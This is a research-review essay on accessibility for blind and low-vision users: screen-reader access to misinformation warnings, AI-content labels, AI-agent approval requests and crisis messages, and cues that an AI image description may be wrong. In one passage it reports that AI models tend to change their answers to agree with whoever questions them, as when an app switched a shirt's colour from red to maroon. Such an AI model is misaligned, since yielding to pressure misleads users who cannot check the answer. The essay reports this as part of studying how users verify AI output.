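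Social media platforms put warnings on posts that may be false. Some warnings are covers, which hide the post until the user chooses to see it, and others are labels on a visible post. Sharevski and Zeidieh (2023), in *Designing and Conducting Usability Research on Social Media Misinformation*, report on interviews with 29 blind and low-vision users of YouTube, Facebook and TikTok. About 62% had not noticed the labels or paid no attention when their screen reader read them out. Only 28% used them to judge whether a post was reliable.

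That 28% is eight people, which leaves 21 (72.4%) who did not use the labels. Some of them heard a label and chose not to rely on it, so 72.4% is not the share of people who could not access the labels. Participants complained that Facebook did not identify its fact-checkers and that YouTube's labels had confusing text and several links. Some objected to the labels as an intrusion on free speech, and one proposal was to remove them. The study cannot show how much inaccessible design contributed to people not using the labels, because it had no sighted comparison group and sighted people also often ignore warnings that don't interrupt them.

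In *I Don't Think TikTok Really Cares About the Truth*, Sharevski and Zeidieh (2025) interviewed 13 blind and low-vision users and found TikTok's warning cues inaccessible in 93% of cases. Participants asked for "audio frictions", sounds or speech that would warn them and explain why a video might be misleading.

Participants in the 2023 study wanted platforms to put warnings before the content and to use covers more often. These covers also need to be in the code that screen readers use. Stanford's *Accessibility for Trust and Safety Flows* points out that a screen reader may ignore a purely visual overlay, so a blind user could hear the post without knowing that the platform had covered it.

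This failure would also distort the usual measures of whether warnings work. *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions* (Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy, 2025) lists measures such as how often people click on a warning, share the post or believe it afterwards. If a blind user shares a post because the screen reader skipped the warning, the data will look as though the user noticed the warning and rejected it. Time spent on a warning is no more reliable. Zubairu and colleagues note that a long pause may simply mean confusion.

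Someone who understands a warning may still be unable to act on it. For *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design*, Hosamane, Walters and colleagues (2025) spent more than two hours with each of 15 visually impaired iPhone users as the participants tried to report, block and filter content on Facebook or X. All used VoiceOver, and most had used screen readers for about a decade. The researchers built test accounts and used placeholders such as "[placeholder for hateful slur]" to avoid exposing anyone to real abuse.

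Hosamane and colleagues sort the difficulties into three costs. Learning costs come from finding a control and working out what it does. Compliance costs come from getting through several pages with inconsistent layouts. Psychological costs include the stress of not knowing whether the report went through, because the platforms often hid the outcome. A small obstacle early on makes each later step harder. They also cite a study of blind TikTok users who struggled to report harassment, some of whom were unfairly penalized themselves.

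### Habituation and the price of interrupting

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something that recurs. Sharevski and Zeidieh could not measure it in their email study, but they asked participants who had opened several flagged messages how well the warnings had held their attention. One said that after the first warning they had paid attention to the sender and subject instead. Another said that at high speech rates the long text made the important words, "spam" and "phishing", hard to pick out, so they moved on.

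Blind users probably have more reason than sighted users to skip a repeated warning, because they have to listen to its opening words to recognise it instead of glancing at it.

Designers sometimes vary visual warnings to prevent habituation. Lau and Peterson cite research in which sighted people were less likely to ignore the safe option when the buttons appeared in random positions. Their own participants wanted consistency. One asked for the same phrase in every warning so that she could search for it, and several moved through the options by keyboard in the order they expected. Random positions would slow them down and could lead them to press the wrong button. Lau and Peterson leave this conflict to future research. A sensible starting point would be to keep the sound, position and button names the same in every warning and vary only the reason, which should come early in the text.

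Warnings that interrupt users get their attention, but many users dislike them. In Yu and colleagues' study, 18 of 20 participants wanted an audio alert, but 15 preferred the warning on the same page as the email and only two chose the full overlay. One said the overlay took away "too much control." The researchers suggest keeping the overlay for high-risk emails and putting other warnings at the start of the message body. The results support this placement, since nobody missed the banners there.

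They also expect little warning fatigue, because email filters remove most bad messages before anyone sees them. An AI product that adds a caveat to every answer would warn users far more often, and a bell that works well twice a month could become intolerable at 40 times a day.

### Crisis messages in chatbots

When a user's words suggest suicidal thoughts or self-harm, a chatbot may show a crisis message, typically with a helpline number. None of the studies described here tested these messages with blind users, so the following advice is inferred from studies of emails and web pages.

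The findings on position should apply fairly well to conversations, because people use the same keys to move through them. A blind user could miss a coloured card above the chat or beside the input box as easily as a disclaimer in the footer. Putting the message at the start of the reply, under its own heading, would be better because the user could find it again. The helpline number should be a link that starts a call or a text message, so that a user in distress doesn't have to memorise digits from fast speech.

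A crisis message may not need a loud alert. Missing one can be far more serious than missing a spam warning, but a distinctive alarm could reveal to everyone in the room something the user wanted to keep private. If the chatbot already announces its replies reliably, the crisis message can come first in the reply, without a special sound.

False alarms are likely too. Someone who is grieving, or writing a novel about suicide, might trigger the message in every other reply. A blind user would soon learn to skip it. The chatbot could give the full message once and then use a short link such as "Crisis helplines". If the signs of danger grew stronger, it should give the full message again, with a new first sentence so the user doesn't mistake it for the old one.

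### Approval requests from AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks with several steps, such as booking a trip or editing files. It may ask the user for approval before paying for, deleting or sending something. None of these studies involved agents either. Approval requests differ from banners because the agent waits for an answer, so the task stalls if the user does not hear the request. Claude Code's terminal bell is one way to prevent that.

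Approving something by accident is more dangerous. If a request takes the keyboard focus while the user is typing, their next press of Enter or the space bar could activate the "Allow" button before the screen reader has finished the first word. A sighted user would be more likely to see the request appear. The product could avoid this by announcing the request without moving the focus, or by requiring more than one keystroke to approve a payment or a deletion.

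The wording of the buttons matters for the same reason as with "Looks safe". Here is a request that would be hard to judge by ear, followed by a better version:

- "The agent needs your permission to continue." Buttons: "Allow", "Always allow", "Cancel".
- "Approve payment? £84 to Harbour Hotel, from your Visa card. No refunds." Buttons: "Pay £84", "Do not pay", "Hear booking details".

In the first version, "Cancel" might stop the payment or the whole task, and "Always allow" has no stated limit. In the second, each button makes sense to someone who tabs straight to it. The amount and the recipient come early because people may stop listening when they hear a familiar name. Lau and Peterson's participants discounted warnings about sites they knew, and a user might similarly approve the wrong amount to a hotel they have stayed at before.

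Habituation could be severe with agents. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request a week is harmful, a user who approves everything will be right 349 times out of 350. If each request is 25 words long and the screen reader speaks 300 words a minute, hearing them all takes just over four minutes a day. Few people would listen to every request in full for long. An agent should therefore group routine steps into one request and interrupt separately only for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, much as Yu and colleagues recommend for high-risk emails.

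If the agent makes fewer requests, it also does more without supervision. A sighted user may be able to watch it click through a website and stop it, but a blind user who cannot follow the screen depends on what the agent tells them. Hosamane and colleagues found hidden outcomes in reporting tools, which would be a serious fault in an agent. After each approved action, the agent should state the result, for example "Paid £84 to Harbour Hotel", and add it to a list that the user can reach by heading and check later.

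## Labels on AI-generated images, video and sound

Email and browser warnings come from the software the person is using. A content label usually starts with the tool that made a picture or the person who posted it. A platform then has to pick up the information and display it, and for a blind user, a screen reader also has to read it out. The label can get lost at any of these steps.

### From the file to the screen reader

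A label on a social media post takes this route:

1. The AI tool attaches provenance data (information about where a file came from and how it was made), or the creator ticks a box to declare that they used AI.
2. The platform reads the data or the declaration and decides whether to label the post.
3. The website or app displays a mark, such as "AI info" under the account name.
4. The mark enters the accessibility tree, provided the developer coded it as text or gave it a name.
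5. The screen reader speaks the mark when the user reaches it.

The best-known format for provenance data is C2PA (named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity). A C2PA record contains signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the record is optional, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip it. A file without a record may therefore still be AI-generated. Some companies also hide a watermark in the pixels. Stripping the record doesn't remove the watermark, but later editing can make it undetectable.

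For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded the output of ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals. They also commonly removed the signals afterwards, so a browser extension or screen reader could not recover the information from the file. The researchers also had experts pick out deepfakes, realistic fakes of people or events, among posts on sensitive subjects such as elections. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views, and the platforms had labelled only 33% of them. The EU's AI Act has required machine-readable marks on AI output since August 2026, so more files should carry this data, but labelling still depends on platforms keeping and displaying it.

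Some creators choose not to disclose their use of AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reports an interview with a creator who used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout. The creator considered this a minor adjustment and had not declared it, partly out of worry that viewers would think the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past.

These losses affect everyone. The losses in the next table happen after the platform has decided to label the post or the creator has put a label in the picture. The table's descriptions of what a blind user gets are partly inferred from how screen readers work.

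| How the label appears | Sighted user | Screen reader user |
|---|---|---|
| Words or a logo inside the picture or video | Can read it, if it is large enough | Gets nothing, because the words are pixels and not text |
| An icon with no name in the code | May recognise it | Hears "graphic" or nothing |
| An entry in a three-dot menu | Has to open the menu | Has to open the menu, with no hint that it contains a label |
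| A line in a collapsed description | Has to press "more" | Has to find "more", press it and listen through the description |
| A line that alternates with the location | Sees whichever is showing | May hear only the location |

The visibility of labels also depends on the device. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that TikTok showed its labels in both the app and the browser, while Instagram limited the visibility of its labels on the web.

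The 61% figure covers labels that platforms applied, so the share that reaches blind users can only be lower. Cookie notices give some idea of how much lower. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) ran automated checks on 2,061 websites. Of 1,058 cookie notices, only 37% had a title that a screen reader could find, and only 39% passed a test of whether a screen reader would read the notice straight away. AI labels may be less accessible still, because they are newer and websites have had years to improve their cookie notices.

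### What people noticed on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram

Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on AI labels and blindness in *Signals of Provenance*. They interviewed 13 blind or low-vision people and 15 sighted people in the United States over Zoom, for about an hour each. After answering general questions about AI-generated content, participants shared their screens and opened posts the researchers had chosen from a set of 12. The set included a commercial for a toy shop, a song in an imitation of Ariana Grande's voice, and scenes from *The Great Gatsby* with an actor's face replaced.

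The researchers had rated in advance how hard each item would be to recognise as AI without a label. They expected eight of the 12 to be difficult for blind people and only three for sighted people. Blind people depend entirely on the label for items like the *Gatsby* clip, which kept the film's original sound.

The table shows how many people looked at each possible sign of AI before the interviewer pointed it out.

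| Sign | Blind or low-vision (of 13) | Sighted (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 5 | 4 |
| Description | 3 | 8 |
| Hashtags | 4 | 4 |
| Comments | 1 | 6 |
| Watermark | 0 | 8 |
| One-line platform label | 0 | 5 |
| Platform label inside the expanded description | 1 | 1 |
| Platform label that alternates with the location | 0 | 1 |

Blind and sighted participants mostly missed the platforms' purpose-built AI labels and relied more on ordinary parts of the post. Blind participants did about as well as sighted ones with titles and hashtags, which are plain text, but much worse with anything visual or further down the page.

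Some of the low numbers are due to the study's set-up. Most participants used laptops, where Instagram's alternating label did not appear, and YouTube's one-line label was missing from browsers at the time. But TikTok's one-line label was available, and none of the blind participants found it. The interview had also got everyone thinking about AI before they saw the first post, so people scrolling at home probably notice the labels even less.

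Blind participants described what made the labels hard to notice. One said that checking the screen during a video means listening to the screen reader and the video at once. Another could not tell which to focus on when a YouTube video started automatically. A third went through a page item by item from the top without hearing a label, and blamed the lack of a proper heading structure. A user of the JAWS screen reader found the hashtags only with effort because they came at the end of the description.

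Instagram's alt text could mislead. For a picture of Aitana Lopez, a virtual influencer, it described a model standing confidently against a black pillar in a subway station, with no mention of AI.

Only one blind participant opened YouTube's expanded label, which read "Altered or synthetic content. Sound or visuals were edited or digitally generated." She was not sure what it meant, but took it to mean that someone had edited the video, not necessarily with AI. Another blind participant, speaking as an accessibility specialist, called the wording legalese and said a person with a cognitive disability would learn nothing from it unless they already knew about AI. Hers is the only remark about cognitive impairment in these studies. None of the label studies described here was designed to test labels with people who have dementia, an intellectual disability, aphasia or a brain injury, so it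 is unknown whether a shorter label such as "AI-generated" would work better for them.

### What participants wanted from a label

Participants wanted a short label, and one thought a single sentence was enough. They also wanted to know how much the AI had made, such as the voice, the face or only the background. To reconcile these conflicting wishes, Ide and colleagues propose a layered label that starts with "AI-generated", then adds a sentence naming the tool and what it made, and finally gives a full record to anyone who asks.

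Most people preferred to be told about AI before the video starts, which for blind participants also avoids having two voices speaking at once. One blind man wanted to hear the notice only once, at the start, because repeating it throughout would distract him from the content. A sighted man preferred to learn afterwards, since an early label might prejudice viewers against information worth hearing.

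Both groups asked for labels near the top of the post, and one sighted participant wanted them in the same place on every platform. A blind participant praised YouTube posts that mention AI in the title, because her screen reader announces the title as soon as the page opens. The accessibility specialist wanted a heading identifying the content as AI-generated, with the details underneath.

Blind and sighted participants differed most over how the label should be delivered. Blind participants strongly preferred sound, and one disliked pop-ups because they can be impossible to close when badly coded. Sighted participants liked a visible label because it takes no extra time.

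Nobody has tested whether labels that matched these wishes would work better. The sample was also well educated, with nine of the 13 blind or low-vision participants holding at least a bachelor's degree. The platforms have changed their labels since the study. Every item in it carried some sign of AI that participants could find, so it did not measure how people cope with a fake that has no label. The reasons people missed labels are more likely to hold up than the counts, because they match what blind users said about warnings in email.

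Ide and colleagues also suggest that platforms publish the disclosure in a standard machine-readable form, separate from its appearance. A screen reader could then present it in the way its user prefers, wherever the platform puts the badge. This seems more promising to me than any particular badge design alone.

### What alt text should say about origin

Alt text could include the fact that a picture is AI-generated, along with a description of what it shows. Das, Fiannaca and colleagues (2024), in *From Provenance to Aberrations*, asked 16 people who make AI images and 16 screen reader users what alt text for these images should contain. Each person compared four descriptions of the same image: the prompt that had produced it, the creator's own description, one by accessibility experts and one by an AI model. They then wrote or dictated an ideal version, usually by adapting one of the four.

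Twenty-seven of the images that both groups judged had a visible watermark naming the AI model. Creators mentioned the watermark in only five of their original descriptions, but in 16 of their ideal ones. Screen reader users included it for 23 of the 27 images. That number probably overstates the demand, because people often started from the experts' version, which always mentioned the watermark. Still, they could have deleted the mention, and most firmly favoured keeping it.

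The experts' literal description of the watermark, as a name written near the bottom right corner, caused confusion. For a picture of a robot at an easel, one screen reader user wondered whether this was the robot's name. Nine of the 16 participants had not known what AI images were before the study, so a model's name meant little to them. Another participant suggested putting "Image made by" before the name.

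Das and colleagues recommend putting a plain phrase such as "AI-generated image" at the end of the alt text, where people can easily skip it. They suggest adding "possibly" if the writer is only guessing from how the picture looks. The phrase also has to refer clearly to the picture, because AI often writes the alt text as well. Someone who hears "A dog on a beach. AI-generated" cannot tell whether AI made the picture or only the description. One of Ide and colleagues' participants mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft Word add "AI generated" to automatic descriptions.

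Some people object to using alt text for AI disclosure at all. Some creators felt it should describe what is in the picture, not how someone made it. One screen reader user accepted a description of oddly shaped hands but thought attributing them to an AI model was just an opinion. The accessibility specialist in Ide and colleagues' study said disclosure is "not the job of alt text", which videos don't have. She also doesn't trust alt text written by software. Facebook had once described a photo of her dog as a child and a cat.

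In the strongest reply, a participant argued that alt text should describe whatever sighted people can see, including a watermark. That settles the question for visible marks, but not for images whose only evidence of AI generation is hidden in the file.

Putting the label at the end of the alt text is also questionable for some pictures. Screen reader users' ideal descriptions averaged 271 characters, or about 45 words, which take nine seconds to hear at 300 words a minute. Anyone who moves on sooner misses the label. This hardly matters in a gallery of AI art, but for a picture that looks like news, "AI-generated image" should probably come first.

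### Recognising a synthetic voice by ear

If blind people could tell real audio from fake by ear, it would matter less that labels fail to reach them. This is a reasonable hope, since many of them listen to synthetic speech all day. Han, Mitra and Billah (2024) tested the idea in *Uncovering Human Traits in Determining Real and Spoofed Audio*, in which 30 blind and 30 sighted people judged 96 short clips as real or fake.

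| Type of clip | Number | Blind listeners correct | Sighted listeners correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real voice | 40 | 67% | 65% |
| Ordinary text-to-speech | 8 | 91% | 84% |
| Deepfake voice | 8 | 58% | 71% |
| Recording of a recording | 40 | 44% | 46% |
| All clips | 96 | 59% | 59% |

Blind listeners were significantly better at recognising text-to-speech and significantly worse at recognising deepfakes, where they did little better than the 50% that guessing would give.

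Participants' comments suggest why. Blind listeners compared each clip with their screen reader's voice and took anything that voice lacks, such as breathing, hesitation, a foreign accent or a mispronounced word, as a sign of a human speaker. This works well for detecting robotic voices but poorly for detecting software that imitates those features. Sighted listeners tended to imagine a face producing the sound and became suspicious when the face seemed wrong.

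These percentages do not apply to voices in general. Han and colleagues used only eight deepfakes, from a 2021 collection, and deliberately chose clips that an automatic detector had got wrong with high confidence. The detector therefore scored zero by design, so their finding that people outperformed it means little. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) found that people with normal hearing recognised 90.3% of clips in which only the sound was fake. Deaf participants recognised 41.2%, and responded to these clips much as they did to real ones, which shows how much access to the sound matters. The study had no comparison with blind listeners, but a blind person faces the corresponding problem with a video in which only the picture is fake.

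Later work supports the idea that blind and sighted people listen differently. In *Perceptual Strategies in Speech Quality Discrimination*, Melnik-Leroy and Navickas asked both groups to detect distortions in synthetic speech. Blind listeners' performance remained steadier as the task got harder. *Not All Listeners Are the Same*, a related poster by the same researchers, reports that sound cues that helped one group could be useless or confusing to the other. Both studies tested how people judge sound quality, not whether they can tell if a voice is real, so they do not show that blind people would now do better at detecting deepfakes.

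Han and colleagues conclude that audio needs watermarks that people can hear. One idea is to replace a small part of a deepfake recording with an obviously robotic voice, which blind listeners would recognise at once. Another is to briefly remove the sound of breathing. They tested neither, and the second seems too subtle for someone who doesn't know what to listen for.

### An origin label is not a verdict on truth

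An "AI-generated" label doesn't show whether content is true, though people easily take the label to mean "false" and its absence to mean "true". A charity may illustrate accurate figures with an AI picture, and a genuine photo of a flood may circulate with the wrong year and country.

Provenance data has the same limit. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) explains that a valid record can document how a file was produced but cannot verify that the event it depicts happened. The information about origin may also be too crude. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes how someone could make a trivial edit to a real photo with an AI tool, causing a simple checker to report the whole photo as AI-generated or modified. Anyone who wanted to discredit the photo could then point to the label.

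Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people, who rated whether news posts were true. Each post paired a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made picture. Labelling the AI pictures reduced belief in the false claims shown with them, as intended. But it also made people more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. The participants seem to have relied on the label instead of thinking about the claim.

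The same shortcut could mislead blind users whose screen reader skips the labels. If they know that a platform labels AI pictures, they may trust false posts more than they would on a platform with no labels. An inaccessible label may therefore be worse than none, though nobody has tested this.

More detailed labels may help, up to a point. LeeYouk built a test feed in which creators explain how and why they used AI and mark the parts of a picture that it generated. In a study with 15 creators and 15 viewers, viewers used these details to judge posts and became more aware of partial edits. Viewers who approved of a disclosure did not always trust the content, which is appropriate. The feed marks the generated parts by blurring them, so a blind user would need the same information in words, such as "AI added the smoke on the left".

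### Three places for a label

The comparison below combines the findings above with how the formats work. No study has tested the three placements against each other.

| Placement | Who gets it | Main weakness | If someone reposts the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the alt text | Screen reader users, for still images | Sighted users do not see it, and it may come after a long description | Usually lost, because alt text belongs to the page |
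| As text beside the item | Anyone who can see or hear the page | Easy to miss if it comes after the item or in a menu | Lost unless the new platform labels the post again |
| Spoken at the start | Anyone who can hear, including people who cannot read the label | Deaf users miss it, it takes time, and a still image has no soundtrack | Stays in the soundtrack unless someone cuts it |

A text label beside the image, video or audio is the best default because it suits every format and gives sighted and blind users the same information. In the code, the label should come under a heading and before the image or play button, so that screen reader users don't have to listen to it while a video is playing. This only works if the video doesn't play automatically.

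A spoken label is worth the time when the sound could deceive, as with a cloned voice, or when people are likely to pass the file on. "This video was made with AI" takes 2.4 seconds at 150 words a minute. That is 0.4% of a ten-minute documentary but 16% of a 15-second clip, so creators of short clips would be tempted to cut it. Alt text is a useful addition for pictures with a visible watermark, and a fallback for people who post on a platform that has no label of its own.

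For the *Gatsby* clip, a screen reader user moving down the page could then hear:

- "Video altered with AI, heading level 3."
- "AI replaced an actor's face. The voices are from the original film."
- "Play, button."

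## Showing a blind user that an answer may be wrong

A blind person who doubts an AI description of a photo usually can't check it by looking at the photo, as a sighted person could. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who asked an app whether there was any blue mould on his cheese. The app said there was no visible mould, with no hint that it might be wrong, but a friend nearby could see some.

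An uncertainty cue should tell blind users that an answer may be wrong, so that they rely on it about as much as its accuracy warrants. This is called calibrated trust. Someone who trusts the app too much might eat unsafe food, while someone who trusts it too little might throw away good food or go back to asking other people about everything.

### How people check answers now

For *Everyday Uncertainty*, Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 blind screen reader users in the United States. The users expected AI errors and preferred tasks where they could use other things they knew to catch them. One man was about to microwave a package that Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for describing photos and reading labels, had called a hot pie, but he checked and found it was macaroni and cheese. A woman shopping for clothes combined the app's description with the shop's label because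 she wanted at least two sources. Another man, choosing photos to post, didn't care if the AI named the wrong kind of tree, as long as he learned whether the picture showed scenery or people.

These checks don't always work. A blind member of the research team switched the buttons on a radiator panel on and off to see whether Be My AI, another photo-describing app, would detect the change. The app got details wrong, such as describing the power button as green when it was unlit, but he learned this only when he asked his partner.

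Many people check answers by repetition. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*. One takes three or four pictures from different angles and trusts the app's answer if it is "bottle" three times. Another scans the barcode first and then checks whether the description matches. A third likes to challenge the app. When this participant asked whether a shirt was really red, the app apologised and changed its answer to maroon. The correction may have been genuine, but AI models also tend to agree with whoever questions them, and the participant had no way to tell which had happened.

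Technical advice is easier to test than a photo description, but testing it takes time. The 14 blind people interviewed for *Finding the Signal in the Noise* asked chatbots for help with their computers. If a chatbot invents a menu option, a sighted user can see that it isn't there, but a blind user has to go through the menu item by item and may still wonder whether they missed it. One man searched his menus repeatedly before he realised that ChatGPT had mixed instructions for his iPhone's screen reader into its advice about JAWS. Another, who refused to follow advice like "just reset it" because a reset could wipe out the settings he relies on, said a chatbot should just say when it doesn't know.

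Checking takes so much effort that people leave many answers unchecked. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who regularly used AI to describe images. More than half said they rarely or never checked a product description with a sighted person. Over 45% said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medicine label.

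### How often the answers are wrong

Garg and colleagues also tested four AI models on 1,859 photos of household products, all taken by blind people and clear enough for the researchers to identify the product. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, because "a can of beans" is little help to someone looking for kidney beans. The table shows the share of incorrect captions.

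| Model | Good photo | Blurred, rotated, badly framed or otherwise faulty | Two or more faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5% | 25.1% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3% | 28.3% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 13.9% | 55.9% | 63.9% |
| Molmo 72B | 13.2% | 63.9% | 72.2% |

Some of the failures were only missing details, but others were made-up content, as when Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup.

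Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues measured errors in everyday use of an app built on GPT-4o. For two weeks in late 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people used the app, and the researchers checked its answers against the photos. The app's opening descriptions had no errors in 91.8% of cases, but it got 22.2% of follow-up questions wrong or partly wrong, out of 549 that the photo could answer. For questions about text, the figure was 34.6%, which understates the error rate because the total includes questions the app didn't answer. Of the 118 text questions it did answer, 54 answers (46%) contained something false. Many of the errors were hard to notice, such as a wrong cooking time or a dose of 100 mg confused with 200 mg.

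Participants nevertheless rated the answers 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness on average. Low ratings typically came from people who had found the mistake because they acted on an answer immediately or asked someone sighted. High ratings from people who could not check the answers are weak evidence of accuracy.

All of these models are now old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, still failed many tasks chosen to expose their weak spots, but those tasks did not use blind people's photos. Even as the exact percentages change, models will probably still do worse on bad photos than on good ones, because a blurred digit contains less information.

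### Hedged wording

The simplest cue is a hedge, such as "appears to be" or "possibly". In 2017, MacLeod and colleagues found that blind people assumed automatic captions were correct. Researchers at that time also tried adding phrases like "there's a small chance I could be wrong". Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), who recount this work in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, point out that a single hedge no longer suits a whole answer. A modern description can be a paragraph long, with some details that are certainly right, such as "a bar chart", and others that may well be wrong, such as "the highest price is $284,359".

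Chen and colleagues also observed how blind people react to hedges when they asked 15 of them to point out anything unreliable in AI descriptions of images. When participants heard only one description of an image, they questioned 24 claims, five of them because the language was tentative. One woman judged the description of a graph about Taylor Swift's albums to be very reliable because it never said "perhaps" or "there may be", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

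Listeners therefore notice hedges, but they take the absence of a hedge as a sign of accuracy. This is safe only if the model hedges when it should. The app in the diary study declined some questions about private information, but it still gave a confident-sounding answer when text was unreadable.

A useful hedge specifies which detail is doubtful and why. A listener who hears "This appears to be a medicine box, possibly for adults" has to guess what is in doubt. With "Ibuprofen tablets. I can't read the strength because of glare", they know that they can probably rely on the drug name but need to check the strength.

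### Stated confidence

A percentage seems more precise than a hedge. If an app labels 100 answers "80% sure" and about 80 are right, its confidence is well calibrated. A user can then decide that 80% is good enough for choosing a soup but not for taking a tablet.

It is hard to get a number that shows how likely an answer is to be right. A model assigns probabilities to the words it produces, but companies often don't give app developers access to them, and a likely word can still be part of a false statement. Developers can instead ask the model to rate its own confidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested such ratings in two small vision models by varying parts of their written reasoning. The models' confidence in what they had seen barely changed in roughly 64–73% of cases, rising to 70–79% in a model with extra training to improve its confidence ratings. Such a rating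 could still reflect how hard the picture is to interpret, but it is poor evidence that the model has checked its own work.

Another approach is to have a separate system score the answer. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) developed quality scores for the explanations that vision models give, and tested them with sighted crowdworkers. The paper warns that people might rely too heavily on the scores. A blind user could not check the score by looking at the picture, just as they cannot check the answer that way.

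### Several answers side by side

Blind people already run a photo through several apps and look for contradictions. Chen and colleagues automated this check. Their prototype works in four steps:

1. It sends the photo and the user's question to three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), three times each. The nine descriptions differ because models choose their words partly at random, and because different models have different weaknesses.
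2. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits each description into small claims, such as "the shirt is red".
3. It groups claims about the same thing. "A red shirt" and "a crimson top" count as agreement, while "the shirt is orange" is a disagreement.
4. It presents the result in two forms. A merged description joins the alternatives with "or", and a shorter summary lists what the models agreed on, what they disagreed on and what only some of them mentioned.

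Users can choose how the merged description presents the level of support for a detail. In one example, five of the nine descriptions called a coffee table marble, three called it glass and one called it wood. Users can hear this as percentages ("marble, 56%"), words ("moderately supported"), a count for each model, or just the alternatives.

Rephrasing the question can also produce different answers. When the researchers asked Gemini whether some clothes matched, it said not really, but when they asked whether the clothes went well with each other, it called them a fairly standard casual combination. The prototype offers rephrasing as an option, but the experiment used identical questions.

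The 15 participants were aged 22 to 57 and had all used AI image descriptions before. Nine were totally blind and six had some light perception. Each person worked through nine images chosen because they were difficult. These included maps and graphs, poor photos taken by blind people, and images that raised matters of taste, such as how a room looked. Participants got a single description for three of the images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the summary with the merged description for the last three. They had up to four minutes per image to name anything that seemed wrong, speculative or a matter of opinion.

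| | Single description | List of nine | Summary and merged description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims questioned per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Wrong or speculative claims correctly identified | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions identified | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The main result is that people flagged 4.9 times as many claims as unreliable, up from 0.53 to 2.62 per image. These averages include false alarms, but the number of claims correctly flagged as wrong or speculative also rose about fivefold, from 18 to 91. False alarms increased too, but made up a smaller share of the claims people questioned.

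Part of the increase may be because nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and so more mistakes to find. The experiment measured how many mistakes people caught, not the share they missed, so its results cannot separate this effect from better judgement. Participants also knew they were looking for errors, whereas people reading their post usually aren't looking for them.

Still, people's reasons for questioning the descriptions suggest that the comparison itself helped. When they had only one description, they mostly questioned it for lacking detail, which is a weak sign of error. When they had several, about 95% of the claims they questioned were ones on which the descriptions differed.

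The list and the summary both did significantly better than a single description, and the difference between the two was small. But 11 of the 15 participants ranked the summary first, and 13 said the list was too much to take in because they had to remember each description while listening to the next. They disagreed about how to hear the level of support. Five preferred counts for each model, four preferred percentages, four wanted no indicator, and two preferred words like "moderately supported", which others found ambiguous.

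The method can reveal an omission only if at least one description mentions the missing detail, so it won't reveal a warning that all nine leave out. And because an AI model sorts the claims, it could merge two that conflict.

### Ten readings of a use-by date

Suppose someone photographs a packet of ham and the app reads the label ten times, using several models. Six readings give the use-by date as 12 May and four give it as 17 May.

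The app splits each reading into the product, the type of date and the date itself. All ten agree on the ham and on "use by". For the date, it has to recognise that "12 May" and "12/05" are the same on a British packet, whereas on an American one "12/05" would mean 5 December. It is left with one disagreement, and the user should hear something like this:

- "Sliced ham. Use-by date unclear: 12 May or 17 May."
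- "Six of ten readings said 12 May. Go by 12 May unless someone can check the packet."
- "To try again, smooth the plastic over the date and take another photo."

As with the medicine label earlier, the message starts with the doubt. The app gives the count instead of claiming to be "60% sure", because six out of ten measures how often the readings agreed. Both dates might be wrong. The app advises going by the earlier date because wasting some ham is better than food poisoning. The advice would be the same if six readings had given 17 May.

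Now suppose all ten readings say 17 May. If each reading independently had a 20% chance of mistaking a 2 for a 7, the chance of all ten doing so would be

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. But the readings are not independent, because they all come from the same photo. If a crease in the plastic makes the 2 look like a 7, every model may read it as a 7.

In a hypothetical set of 100 such packets, all ten readings are right for 75, the readings differ for 20, and a crease produces the same wrong date every time for the other five. The readings are therefore unanimous for 80 packets, and five of those 80 dates (about 6%) are wrong. Reading each photo a thousand times would not remove those five errors.

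Different models can make the same mistake. When Garg and colleagues showed their four models a badly framed image of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero, three called it a zero-sugar Pepsi and the fourth said Dr Pepper, so a majority vote would have picked Pepsi. All four identified a can of Manwich, a sauce for minced-beef sandwiches, as plain tomato sauce, apparently because of the tomatoes on the label.

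An AI's description of a picture can be misleading even when a human confirms it. One of Tang and colleagues' participants recounted an online post about a picture that an AI had described as someone's hands on a braille book. An interpreter from Aira, a service that employs trained sighted describers, confirmed the description. When the picture was shared with a group, the supposed book turned out to look more like a sheet of candy buttons.

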